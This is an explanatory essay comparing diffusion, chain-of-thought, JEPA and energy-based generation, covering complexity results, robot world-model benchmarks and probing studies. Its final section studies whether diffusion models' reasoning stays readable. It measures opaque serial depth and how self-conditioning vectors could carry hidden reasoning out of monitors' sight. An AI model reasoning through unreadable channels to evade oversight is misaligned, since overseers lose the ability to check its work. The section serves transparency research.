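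Masked diffusion and chain of thought can each simulate the other, so the main difference is the number of rounds. A diffusion model can reproduce T steps of reasoning about an N-token prompt in T denoising steps, but Svete and Sabharwal's construction needs T + (N + T)² positions, or about four million for 1,000 steps and a 1,000-token prompt. The squared term comes from imitating causal attention with two-way attention, and it disappears if the diffusion model uses causal attention. In the other direction, simulating 10 denoising steps of a 32-layer network over 2,000 positions could take a chain of thought 640,000 tokens, because the model has to write out the whole sequence again after each step.

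Parallel steps help little with some problems, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, where each gate may depend on the one before. If NC is smaller than P, no diffusion model can solve this circuit problem in a number of steps that grows only as a power of log n. Svete and Sabharwal conclude that ordinary chain of thought suits such problems better, since it can also use a key-value cache.

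Diffusion's advantage depends on choosing the order in which positions are filled. Svete and Sabharwal prove that a diffusion model can't compute anything outside AC0 if the program picks positions at random and the network's predictions are perfect for every possible set of blanks. The program will sometimes pick the position of the final answer first, before any of the working is done. The network must then predict the answer perfectly from the prompt alone in one pass, which is possible only if a single pass can solve the problem. Most theorems about the errors of parallel sampling use much the same assumptions, so they are a poor guide to multi-step reasoning. A planner can leave the answer blank until the working is finished, and the network then needs accurate predictions only for the easy blanks at each stage.

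### One layer of gates per step

*Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen, 2026) gives a more direct construction. In each step, the diffusion model writes the results of one layer of gates, so the number of steps equals the depth of the circuit. Choosing the tokens independently causes no errors here, because each gate's result depends only on earlier layers, and any random bit that several gates share gets its own token first. The known way to simulate a circuit with chain of thought writes one gate's result at a time, so the number of steps grows with the number of gates.

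For the 1,024 numbers, a diffusion model needs 10 steps instead of 1,023, if each token can hold an entire number. But it does more work in total, because each step processes the whole sequence of 2,047 tokens (1,024 numbers and 1,023 results). Ten steps process 20,470 positions, while an autoregressive model with a cache processes 2,047.

The comparison is also between two particular constructions, and a cleverer chain of thought might need fewer steps. For example, TC0 circuits can add a whole list of numbers in constant depth, so a transformer with enough precision could in principle do it in one pass. This makes addition weaker evidence of a real gap than the cup game.

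An ordinary masked model can't erase anything, so it has to keep every intermediate result. The next table applies Jiang and colleagues' formulas to a calculation with a million layers of 1,000 gates each.

| Method | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, one gate per token | About 1 billion | About 1 billion |
| Masked diffusion | About 1 million | About 1 billion |
| Masked diffusion with remasking | About 1 million | 2,040 |
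| Diffusion that can overwrite tokens | About 1 million | 1,020 |

With remasking, the model alternates between two blocks of 1,000 tokens, blanking one while it reads the other. If it can overwrite tokens directly, it needs only one block. In both cases, the remaining tokens store the number of the current circuit layer in binary. To use that number, the network needs slightly more depth, which grows with the logarithm of the circuit's depth.

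### The parity separation

Jiang and colleagues also prove that revision lets a model generate texts that it couldn't otherwise generate in the same number of steps and amount of space. The task is to write a string of n bits that has an even number of 1s, choosing every such string with equal probability.

A model that can overwrite tokens needs two steps. In the first, it fills every position except the last with a random bit and puts a 0 in the last. In the second, it replaces each bit after the first with 1 if it differs from its left neighbour and 0 otherwise.

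| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The new string has four 1s, and the number of 1s is always even. Each 1 after the first position marks a place where the old string changed. Because the old string ends in 0, it changes an even number of times if it starts with 0 and an odd number of times if it starts with 1. When it starts with 1, the new string does too, and that extra 1 makes the total even. Each position in the new string depends only on the same position in the old string and its neighbour, so the conversion takes very little computation.

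Without revision, the bits filled in at the first step are final, and the remaining bits have to make the total even. If only a few blanks were left, a network that filled them correctly would reveal the parity of all the bits already in place. A theorem that Johan Håstad published in 2014 shows that AC0 circuits can hardly do better than chance at computing this parity. For long enough strings, each step therefore has to leave at least the square root of the number of blanks it started with, so no fixed number of steps can fill in the whole string correctly.

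In the earlier discussion of sampling errors, the program generated 1,000 coin tosses with an even number of heads in two steps, filling in 999 tosses and then the last one. That count assumed a perfect network. An AC0 network can't predict the last toss, because it can't compute whether the first 999 contain an odd or even number of heads. An autoregressive model with the same kind of network can't predict it either.

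The proof needs no unproved assumption, but the result is narrow. Revision here mostly saves space, because an ordinary masked model with n spare blanks could also finish in two steps by writing the first row of bits in the blanks and the second row in the answer. The result also depends on limiting the network to AC0, since a network in TC0 could count the 1s. Jiang and colleagues argue that AC0 is the realistic choice because actual transformers use fixed precision.

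### Any order, or any edit?

Unlike autoregression, masked diffusion can write several tokens per step and choose which positions to fill. In *On Powerful Ways to Generate*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of choosing positions by comparing two models that both write one token per step and use two-way attention over the same blanks. They prove that free order by itself adds almost nothing to what a model can compute. A left-to-right model with a few more layers can write each step as a position and a token, such as "row 5, column 3: 7", and then use attention to find the entries wherever they are. Its output is a list of moves, so a program must then put the tokens in their places. This fits the Sudoku results, in which an autoregressive model did nearly as well as diffusion once it had learned a solving order.

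Both kinds of model share a limit because neither erases anything. Yang and colleagues show that masked diffusion with room for S tokens can't solve problems that need more than roughly S³ sequential operations. With polynomial space, it can therefore solve only problems in P.

Any-process generation lets the model turn tokens back into blanks, and insert or delete blanks. The model can therefore try a possibility, erase it and reuse the space for the next. With polynomial space, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. PSPACE includes the NP-complete problems, such as large generalised Sudokus, whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find.

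Reusing space makes a model more powerful only if P and PSPACE differ, which nearly everyone believes. It saves memory, not time. A hundred positions that each hold a 0 or a 1 have about 10³⁰ possible states, and solving the hardest problems may require going through a large share of them. Autoregressive systems can also reuse space if a program around the model lets it summarise its notes and discard the originals. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this would work, but consider the training data it would need contrived.

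### When the next token is hard to compute

Every distribution over texts has exact next-token probabilities, but an efficient network may not be able to compute them. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) constructs a distribution for which it can't. Each text is a logical formula followed by a string of 0s and 1s that gives values to the formula's variables and makes the formula true. It is easy to check whether a finished text meets this condition.

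The first digit of the solution is the hard part. A model must give "1" a probability above zero exactly when some solution starts with 1. Suppose we add a switch to any formula as a new first variable, so that the solutions are all zeros, or a 1 followed by a solution to the original formula. The probability of "1" is then above zero exactly when the original formula has a solution, so a model with the right probabilities would solve SAT, which is NP-complete. Lin and colleagues prove that even approximating the probabilities within a constant factor is too hard.

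More training doesn't help, because the theorem covers every possible setting of the weights, as long as their number grows only polynomially with the length of the text. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that simple filtering can also create such a distribution. If P and NP differ, there is an efficient autoregressive model and an easy test such that no efficient autoregressive model can produce exactly the first model's outputs that pass the test.

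Lin and colleagues describe three kinds of model that avoid this limit. An energy-based model gives each whole text a score without making the scores add up to one, so it can represent the distribution but is hard to sample from. A lookup model stores the answers in a table that may grow exponentially. The third kind writes hidden text before the visible text, as models do with chain of thought. For example, it could choose a solution in the hidden text, then write out a formula that the solution satisfies, followed by the solution itself. Sampling from such a model is easy, but the total probability of a visible text is hard to compute because many hidden texts could lead to it.

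This trick works only when the model can choose the formula. If a user supplies the formula, the model has to solve it, and diffusion models face the same difficulty.

A model might also sample the next token correctly without being able to compute its probability. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) takes this possibility into account. One of its examples is a number followed by its prime factors, such as 8,633 and then 89 and 97. A model writing from left to right without notes would have to factorise the number it had just written. A model that can insert tokens anywhere can write the factors first and then put their product in front. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that, for large primes, if factorising is hard, a non-autoregressive program can produce this distribution exactly,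 while the output of any efficient autoregressive model is almost completely different from it.

Reversing the order would fix that example. However, Arnon and colleagues also construct a distribution that a model can generate efficiently by insertion but not in any fixed order. They assume that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them. Some such assumption is necessary. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) explains that without one-way functions, any distribution that a program can sample efficiently would have an efficient and nearly exact autoregressive model.

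### Do the hardness assumptions still hold?

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a popular assumption in proofs of this kind. ETH held that solving 3-SAT, a standard form of SAT, with n variables takes time that grows as 2 to the power of some constant times n. The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows only as n log log n / √(log n), according to Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

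This is still far slower than polynomial time. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is a plain exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input that could fit in a computer. P versus NP also remains open, as Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026).

The main results rest on other assumptions.

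| Result | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A constant number of denoising steps gives only AC0 | None |
| Revision helps to generate strings of even parity | None |
| Chain of thought can't handle all regular languages in about log n steps | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Some problems in P need many denoising steps | NC ≠ P |
| Editing solves more problems in polynomial space | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Some next-token probabilities are too hard to compute | No polynomial-size circuits for NP-complete problems |
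| Insertion can beat every fixed order | One-way functions exist |

The refutation of ETH contradicts none of these. The assumption about circuits for NP-complete problems is the closest to it because both concern SAT, but an algorithm that takes more than polynomial time doesn't provide polynomial-size circuits. A further theorem by Arnon and colleagues is less secure. It states that some distributions are easy to sample but hard to generate even by insertion, and it assumes "very hard-to-invert" one-way functions. OpenAI's algorithm, announced ten days after they posted the theorem, can speed up the inversion of some functions, so someone should check whether the assumption still holds in the form they need.

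### Can training find these solutions?

The impossibility theorems hold however a model is trained, because they rule out every choice of weights. The proofs that a model can compute something are weaker evidence about real models, since training may not find the weights that work. In the path-star task, for example, a transformer can represent the solution, but ordinary next-token training fails to find it.

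The planner in Svete and Sabharwal's proofs has to work out which positions hold which intermediate results, and this takes division and remainders. A fixed-precision transformer can't calculate these, so the construction supplies them in the vectors that encode each token's position. Svete and Sabharwal know of no results on whether a network can learn such a planner, and related work suggests that it would be difficult. Most programs used in practice choose which positions to fill by the model's confidence. In theory, this method is general enough to express the same plans, but no one has shown that training on ordinary text teaches a model to be most confident about the positions it should fill first.

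Yang and colleagues trained small models to edit. In one task, the model must separate two points in a graph by removing as few links as possible, and it learns from examples of a step-by-step method. The editing model was at least 99.9 per cent accurate on graphs of four to ten points. An autoregressive model that learned to write the same edits as a list was 90.3 per cent accurate on four points, 43.0 per cent on five and 0.3 per cent on six. With enough written steps, an autoregressive transformer can express any polynomial-time method, including one for this problem. The failure therefore comes from writing the edits as a list or from the training, not from a general limit on left-to-right generation.

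Researchers trained a model with about 200 parameters to compute parity on strings of two bits, and it then worked on strings of any length. It had learned to look at the first two bits, delete any 0s, or both bits if both were 1s, and repeat. This method is easy to learn because each step is the same at every length. But the researchers already knew a good procedure to teach the model, whereas ordinary text rarely records the deletions and false starts that produced it.

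Current diffusion models also use far less computation than the theorems allow. DiffusionGemma's canvas size and number of steps are limited, so for a long calculation it relies on the text in its earlier canvases, much as an autoregressive model relies on its chain of thought.

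## Are world models an alternative to next-token prediction?

A world model predicts how an environment will change, often given an action. In a driving game, it might predict the next frame if the driver steers left. A program can use such predictions to compare actions before taking any of them.

"World model" describes what a model predicts, whereas "autoregressive" and "diffusion" describe how it makes the prediction. A world model can therefore be autoregressive, use diffusion or combine the two. Researchers disagree instead about whether a model should predict raw data, such as pixels and words, and whether next-token training already teaches a language model how the world works.

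### Learning inside a simulation

*AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) traces world models to work on planning and control from the 1970s. The modern version comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which divided a game-playing program into three parts. A vision network compresses each frame into 32 numbers. A memory network predicts the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the action and its record of the past. A controller with only 867 parameters chooses the action.

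The vision and memory networks learned from 10,000 runs of a car-racing game with random actions and no access to the score. Using the vision network alone, the controller averaged 632 points and wobbled on sharp corners. With the memory network's internal state as an extra input, it averaged 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. The controller never compared possible futures, so a world model can help a program act well without explicit planning.

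In a second game, the researchers trained the controller entirely in a simulation made of the memory network's predictions, feeding each one back into the network to get the next. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the controller then worked in the real game without further training. A controller trained this way can learn to exploit mistakes in the simulation. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a partial remedy, which is to make the simulation noisier so that exploiting its mistakes stops working reliably.

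### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Ha and Schmidhuber trained their vision network to reconstruct whole frames, including details that don't matter for driving. In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which never reconstructs the input. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the equations for a robot. An encoder E turns an observation oₜ into a vector, its representation. A predictor P takes that vector and an action aₜ, and predicts the representation of the next observation. Training minimises

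average of ‖P(E(oₜ), aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖² + λR(E)

The first term measures the prediction error. An encoder could make this error zero by giving every observation the same vector, which would make the representations useless. This failure is called collapse. The second term prevents it by penalising encoders whose vectors aren't spread out, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Another common way to prevent collapse is to compute the target vectors with a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

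To plan, the program encodes a picture of the goal and predicts where different action sequences would lead. It chooses the sequence whose predicted representation is closest to the goal's.

The case for this design is that much of what a camera records is unpredictable and irrelevant. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) gives the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. Suppose a ball covers 100 pixels and windblown leaves cover 30,000. If misplacing the ball gives an error of 1 per pixel and the leaves have an unavoidable error of 0.1 per pixel, the leaves add 3,000 to the loss and the ball only 100. AMI Labs makes the same argument in its launch statement, *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026).

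But the unavoidable error is the same for every model, so it makes training noisier without favouring wrong predictions about the ball. Ignoring details can also be a mistake. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) treats the camera's viewpoint as irrelevant when matching photographs to captions, but notes that a model acting through a camera has to keep track of it.

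### V-JEPA 2 and later robot models

Assran and colleagues, then at Meta with LeCun, trained the V-JEPA 2 encoder on more than a million hours of video by hiding parts of each video and having the network predict the representations of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, paired with a record of its movements.

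The representation is larger than the picture. Each frame has 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 196,608 numbers, and its representation has 360,448, so any advantage must come from what the numbers encode.

The researchers tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. The table compares its success rates over 20 trials per task with those of Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements.

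| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2-AC did better at placing a box than at grasping one, even though placing requires a grasp. This is probably because the tasks had different set-ups or goal pictures, so the rows shouldn't be compared with one another.

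In one of the laboratories, the researchers also planned with Cosmos, an NVIDIA video generator with 7 billion parameters. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds, even though it tested 8,000 candidates per action to Cosmos's 800, so it was 150 times as fast per candidate. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of predicting representations, because Cosmos is also a far larger network and had a smaller search.

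The planner looked only one action ahead in this comparison. For pick-and-place tasks, people supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, and so provided much of the long-term plan. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. In one test, the model's top-rated action moved the arm in the right direction but only about half as far as it should have.

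V-JEPA 2-AC is autoregressive, predicting one frame's representation at a time. Its training combines teacher forcing with two-step predictions in which the model's own output is fed back as input. Assran and colleagues say that accumulating errors make longer plans difficult, which is also LeCun's criticism of language models. The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

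Newer models do much better on longer tasks. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) presents a model that learns to propose actions as well as predict their results, so the planner can choose among plausible proposals. The model planned 32.3 times as fast as earlier JEPAs and raised success from 28.6 to 89.7 per cent on tasks involving a lot of physical contact. Success on long tasks rose from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent, so the model still fails more than half of them.

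AMI Labs was valued at $3.5 billion before its March 2026 funding round, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). In September, Begeek's *World models* (2026) described the field's leading companies as silent about their products. For now, the evidence about AMI's approach comes from research papers.

### Does JEPA work for text?

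A basic JEPA has trouble with text because a sentence can often continue in several ways. Suppose an encoder represents "San Diego" as 1 and "New York" as −1, and the two are equally likely to follow "He moved to". The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0, which represents neither city and has an error of 1. If the encoder represented both cities as 0, the error would be 0, but the representation would no longer distinguish between them.

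*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) argues that predicting an average of the possible answers rewards a text encoder for merging different answers, while in images, nearby pixels usually leave less doubt about a missing patch. Continuous diffusion for text starts from a similar average, but its later steps settle on one answer, whereas a basic JEPA makes only one prediction.

Dinh and Vo trained an image JEPA and a text JEPA on 100,000 examples each. The image model stayed stable, but the text model collapsed, with the vectors for different inputs becoming almost identical. The same happened in five repeat runs. They didn't try to optimize either model, so the result shows that the basic method is fragile for text but doesn't rule out a text JEPA that works.

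Most JEPA work on language therefore keeps some form of token prediction. LLM-JEPA adds a second loss to next-token training, which trains the model to predict the representation of one text from that of a matching text, as with a program and its description. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) reports significant gains over ordinary fine-tuning, but notes that the method needs such pairs. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) applies the same idea to masked diffusion. *ER-JEPA* (2026) explains that VL-JEPA, which handles images and text, predicts a vector for its answer and uses a decoder only when it has to produce words.

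Balestriero and LeCun, who both list AMI Labs as an affiliation, make the strongest recent case for a text JEPA without token prediction. They also prove that the next-token loss has the form of a JEPA loss:

−(h · wᵧ) + log Σᵥ exp(h · wᵥ)

Here h is the vector for the text so far, wᵧ is the vector for the true next token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The first term pulls h towards wᵧ. The second prevents collapse by penalising an h that is close to every token's vector. On this view, a language model already predicts a representation, but it learns from a passage and the token that follows it. Balestriero and LeCun instead train their model on two descriptions of the same scene that express the same meaning in different words.

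One test measured how closely the items each text model represents as similar match those of DINOv2, a model trained only on images. For each of 1,024 image–text pairs, the score is the share of the ten nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. A JEPA with 109 million parameters scored 0.184, against 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times as large. When both were trained on the same collection of texts, a JEPA needed 21.6 million samples to match a next-token model trained on 900 million.

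The training pairs can't fully explain this, because a next-token model given pairs of captions for the same image barely improved in a smaller test, from 0.042 to 0.043. But a score of 0.184 still means agreement on fewer than two neighbours in ten. A captioning model that had seen the image also wrote two of the three texts for each web image, which helps in a test of agreement with vision. The JEPA encoder can't write text, so the 42-fold saving doesn't apply to most uses of language models.

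### Frames in sequence, with diffusion inside

The term "world model" implies little about how a model generates its output, as interactive video models show. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind presented in August 2025, turns a text prompt into a scene that a user can walk through, at 24 frames per second. It generates each frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action, so it is autoregressive over frames. Google DeepMind reported that scenes stay consistent for a few minutes. This is impressive for autoregressive generation, since three minutes take 4,320 frames, but short for a simulator.

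World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes its model for generating and reconstructing three-dimensional scenes as an "autoregressive diffusion transformer". The model uses everything in its context to generate what comes next, and can produce up to a minute of video.

Diffusion Forcing, a training method that Boyuan Chen and colleagues published in 2024, explicitly connects the two approaches. Ordinary video diffusion applies the same noise level to every frame. Diffusion Forcing draws a separate level for each frame, so the network learns to handle any mixture of clean and noisy frames and can then generate video in different ways. The table shows possible noise levels partway through generation, from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise).

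| Procedure | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame at a time | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All frames together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Near future first | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The third procedure suits planning, since the next moment is usually more certain than later ones. The method also helps with long videos, because the program can label its own earlier frames as slightly noisy so that the network doesn't treat small mistakes in them as correct. In the researchers' tests, this kept videos stable well beyond the training length, while ordinary next-frame models broke down.

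JEPA and diffusion can also be combined. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) presents S-JEPA, whose predictor learns to clean up a noisy representation of a future frame. The predictor can therefore represent several possible futures, whereas a basic JEPA would average them.

| Model | What it predicts | How |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style language model | The next token | One token at a time |
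| Ha and Schmidhuber's racing model | A compressed frame, given an action | One frame at a time |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | A frame's representation, given an action | One frame at a time |
| Genie 3 | A visible frame, given an action | One frame at a time |
| Atlas | Images and video of a scene | In sequence, with diffusion |
| S-JEPA | A future frame's representation, given actions | By diffusion |

### Scoring whole outputs

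LeCun describes JEPA as a type of energy-based model. Such a model gives an input x and a possible output y a single number, the energy E(x, y), which is low when they fit together. Energies can be turned into probabilities:

p(y | x) = e^(−E(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of e^(−E(x, y)) over all possible outputs y. In the two-city example, if the two real cities have an energy of 0 and "San York" and "New Diego" have an energy of 5, each real city gets a probability of 0.497 and each mixture gets 0.003. For long texts, Z(x) has far too many terms to compute. An energy-based model avoids computing it by searching for an output with low energy.

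An autoregressive model is a special case in which the energy of a text is its total next-token loss and Z is exactly 1. In 2025, Mathieu Blondel and colleagues proved more generally that every energy function over whole texts has a matching set of next-token scores that takes all possible continuations into account. Like the conditional probabilities in the chain rule, those scores may be hard to compute.

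A model that avoids computing Z still has to search for the output with the lowest energy. In slides for a 2022 summer school, LeCun (2022) gives an example with three variables that have two possible values and one that has three. The energy of each of the 24 combinations is a sum of four terms, so checking them all takes 96 calculations. But each term depends on only a few variables, so there are just 16 different term values, and a program can compute those once and then look for the combination with the lowest energy. This shortcut isn't available for a neural network that scores a whole text at once.

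Alexi Gladstone and colleagues tested energy-based language models in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025). Their network starts with a random guess about the next token and improves it in several steps, each of which changes the guess to lower the energy. The models improved up to 35 per cent faster than ordinary transformers as data and computation increased, and extra steps at generation time improved predictions further. However, a model can improve faster and still have a higher loss, and the largest models tested had only 800 million parameters. Each step also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so three steps take about as much computation as nine ordinary predictions. The language models also still generate one token at a time.

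Search looks more worthwhile for robots, where one good action may justify thousands of evaluations. V-JEPA 2-AC's 16 seconds per action is still too slow for most uses, and recent work mainly tries to reduce this time. LeWAM starts the search from better proposals. S-JEPA scores a whole group of actions with the same error it minimised in training, so it doesn't have to predict the states in between one by one.

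### World models inside language models

LeCun also argues that text is too poor a source for learning about the world. Dina reports him saying that a child learns more by watching the world than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. This argument is about training data, so it would not rule out an autoregressive model trained on video. The opposing view is that predicting text accurately already requires a language model to learn how the things described in it behave.

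The best-known evidence is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small GPT model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to make legal moves almost every time. The researchers then trained a small network, called a probe, to work out the position of the pieces from the model's internal vectors. The probe got about 1.7 per cent of the squares wrong, compared with about 26 per cent when the vectors came from an untrained model.

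Li and colleagues also used steering, as in the tests on rhymes, to make the internal vectors represent a different board. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board, which is good evidence that the model used its representation of the board. But Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules, and the model trained on millions of games.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a different result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), when they trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York. The models' turns were nearly always legal, but the street map implied by their answers contained roads that don't exist. A model with a correct map could have planned detours around closed streets, but when the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

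Models trained on random routes learned a better map than those trained on sensible ones, probably because random routes cover more of the possible turns. The loss function and token order were the same, so at least part of the failure comes from the data.

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the orbits of simulated planets, and it predicted their positions well. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, it didn't recover Newton's law of gravity, and different samples of data led to different, meaningless laws. The model had apparently learned rules that were good enough to predict orbits, but not the principle behind them.

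A theorem supports the other side. In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be recovered from the agent's choices. The theorem applies to any architecture or training method. It assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment, and it does not establish whether a particular language model is capable enough to meet the condition.

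Balestriero and LeCun's results also fit a middle position. Language models align more closely with image models as they grow, even though they are trained without images. This happens slowly, partly because they also have to learn about wording and style.

### What would settle the question?

A fair comparison would use the same network, data and computing budget, and change only whether the model predicts tokens, pixels or representations. A second set of runs could change whether it predicts in sequence or by diffusion. The robot comparison between V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos changes what the model predicts, the network's size and the amount of search all at once.

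The tests should use situations missing from the training data, such as closed streets or a robot arm with a heavier load. A model that has only learned common patterns would fail there, while one with an accurate world model should adapt. JEPA models need these tests too, because neither a low prediction error nor agreement with an image encoder shows that a model has learned the effects of its actions.

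If next-token models pass once they have varied enough data, the main argument for JEPA becomes efficiency. If they keep failing where a JEPA trained on the same data succeeds, that would support LeCun's claim that the prediction target is the problem. The taxi experiment suggests trying more varied data first.

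## Can the reasoning of a diffusion model still be read?

When an autoregressive model reasons in writing, the text carries much of the information that links one step to the next. The key-value cache also carries information forward, but only from lower layers to higher ones. The third layer at a new token can use what the second layer computed at earlier tokens, but nothing from higher layers. A calculation with more sequential steps than the network has layers must therefore pass through a written token, which a reader can see.

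Each denoising step in DiffusionGemma passes the next one a draft of 256 tokens and, through self-conditioning, a vector for every position that blends the likely tokens there. The drafts don't appear in the finished answer, and nobody can read the vectors directly. The model could therefore work through several steps of an argument while denoising a single 256-token block and leave only the result in the text.

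Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined this possibility in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). Google DeepMind also built the model. The researchers divide transparency into two parts. Variable transparency means that people can understand snapshots of the model's state as it works. Algorithmic transparency means that people can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its answer. A model might have the first without the second, just as photographs of a whiteboard taken every minute might be legible without showing why someone changed a number.

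### Counting the hidden steps

Suppose a 30-layer network has to write 256 tokens, either one at a time or as a single diffusion block in 12 steps, which is about Google DeepMind's average for DiffusionGemma.

| | One token at a time | Diffusion, readable drafts | Diffusion, unreadable drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | 256 | 12 | 12 |
| Layers in a row, in total | 7,680 | 360 | 360 |
| Layers in a row between readable points | 30 | 30 | 360 |

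A diffusion model does about a twentieth as much computation in sequence as a next-token model. But if neither its drafts nor its vectors can be read, its longest stretch of unreadable sequential computation is 12 times as long as the next-token model's.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this kind of count into a formal measure. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of operations, each using the result of the one before, that doesn't pass through an interpretable point. It counts operations smaller than layers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximation for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens:

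depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

The logarithms come from adding long lists of numbers in pairs. If d and S are both 4,096, each layer counts as 77 operations in a row, and 30 layers count as 2,310.

Engels and colleagues used a program to calculate upper bounds for contexts of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Opaque serial depth, at most | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
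| DiffusionGemma, readable drafts and vectors | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable drafts and vectors | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes the maximum of 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16. The researchers say this may cut the figure to about a third, which would still be nine or ten times Gemma 4's. The program also inflates the numbers for mixture-of-experts models because it counts the work of sorting tokens by expert, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute figures.

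### What the vectors carry

Whether 1.1 or 28.6 is the better figure depends on what the self-conditioning vectors contain. To find out, Engels and colleagues kept only the most probable tokens at each position, at their original probabilities, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. For example, if "nine" has a probability of 0.5 and "ten" has 0.4, both stay, and the other 0.1 is divided among about 262,000 tokens.

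Keeping only eight tokens per position, or only the tokens with a probability of at least 0.03, was enough to match the unmodified model on tests of programming, contest maths and graduate-level science. The rest of the vector is apparently unnecessary for these tasks.

The researchers then checked whether the remaining tokens made sense. They ran the model on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and compared the candidates at each step with the finished text. A token counted as explained if it matched any final token within ten positions of its own, or was among the 50 tokens most similar to one of these.

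With the 0.03 threshold, this rule explained more than 85 per cent of the candidates even in the first steps. It accepts at most about 1,070 different tokens at any position, so a random token from the vocabulary would pass only about 0.4 per cent of the time. Most candidates therefore look like guesses about the coming text. The rule explained a smaller share when the researchers kept eight tokens regardless of probability. Late in the process, the model is often nearly certain of one token and the other seven are mostly noise, though Engels and colleagues can't rule out that those seven carry hidden information.

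The probabilities could also carry information of their own, since they are exact numbers rather than words. A follow-up on the AI Alignment Forum, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, makes this less likely. It reports that the model still performs well when only the most probable token remains, and that the sampler caused most of the performance loss in the earlier test. In rare cases the model needed the fuller vector, but the vector then held only a blend of candidate tokens.

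### Which drafts count as readable?

Sheffield and colleagues, mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a rule that developers can apply before they train a model. A point in the computation counts as readable if the model first learned to produce text or other material that humans can understand there, the outputs at that point are still ordinary tokens, and no later training turned those tokens into a code for something else.

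LLaDA's and Dream's drafts pass because each step takes in and produces only tokens and blanks. Plaid fails because of its noisy vectors, and DiffusionGemma fails because of its self-conditioning vectors, even though its draft tokens are readable. This is compatible with the 1.1 figure because Sheffield and colleagues classify a design by what it allows, while Engels and colleagues measured what one trained model does.

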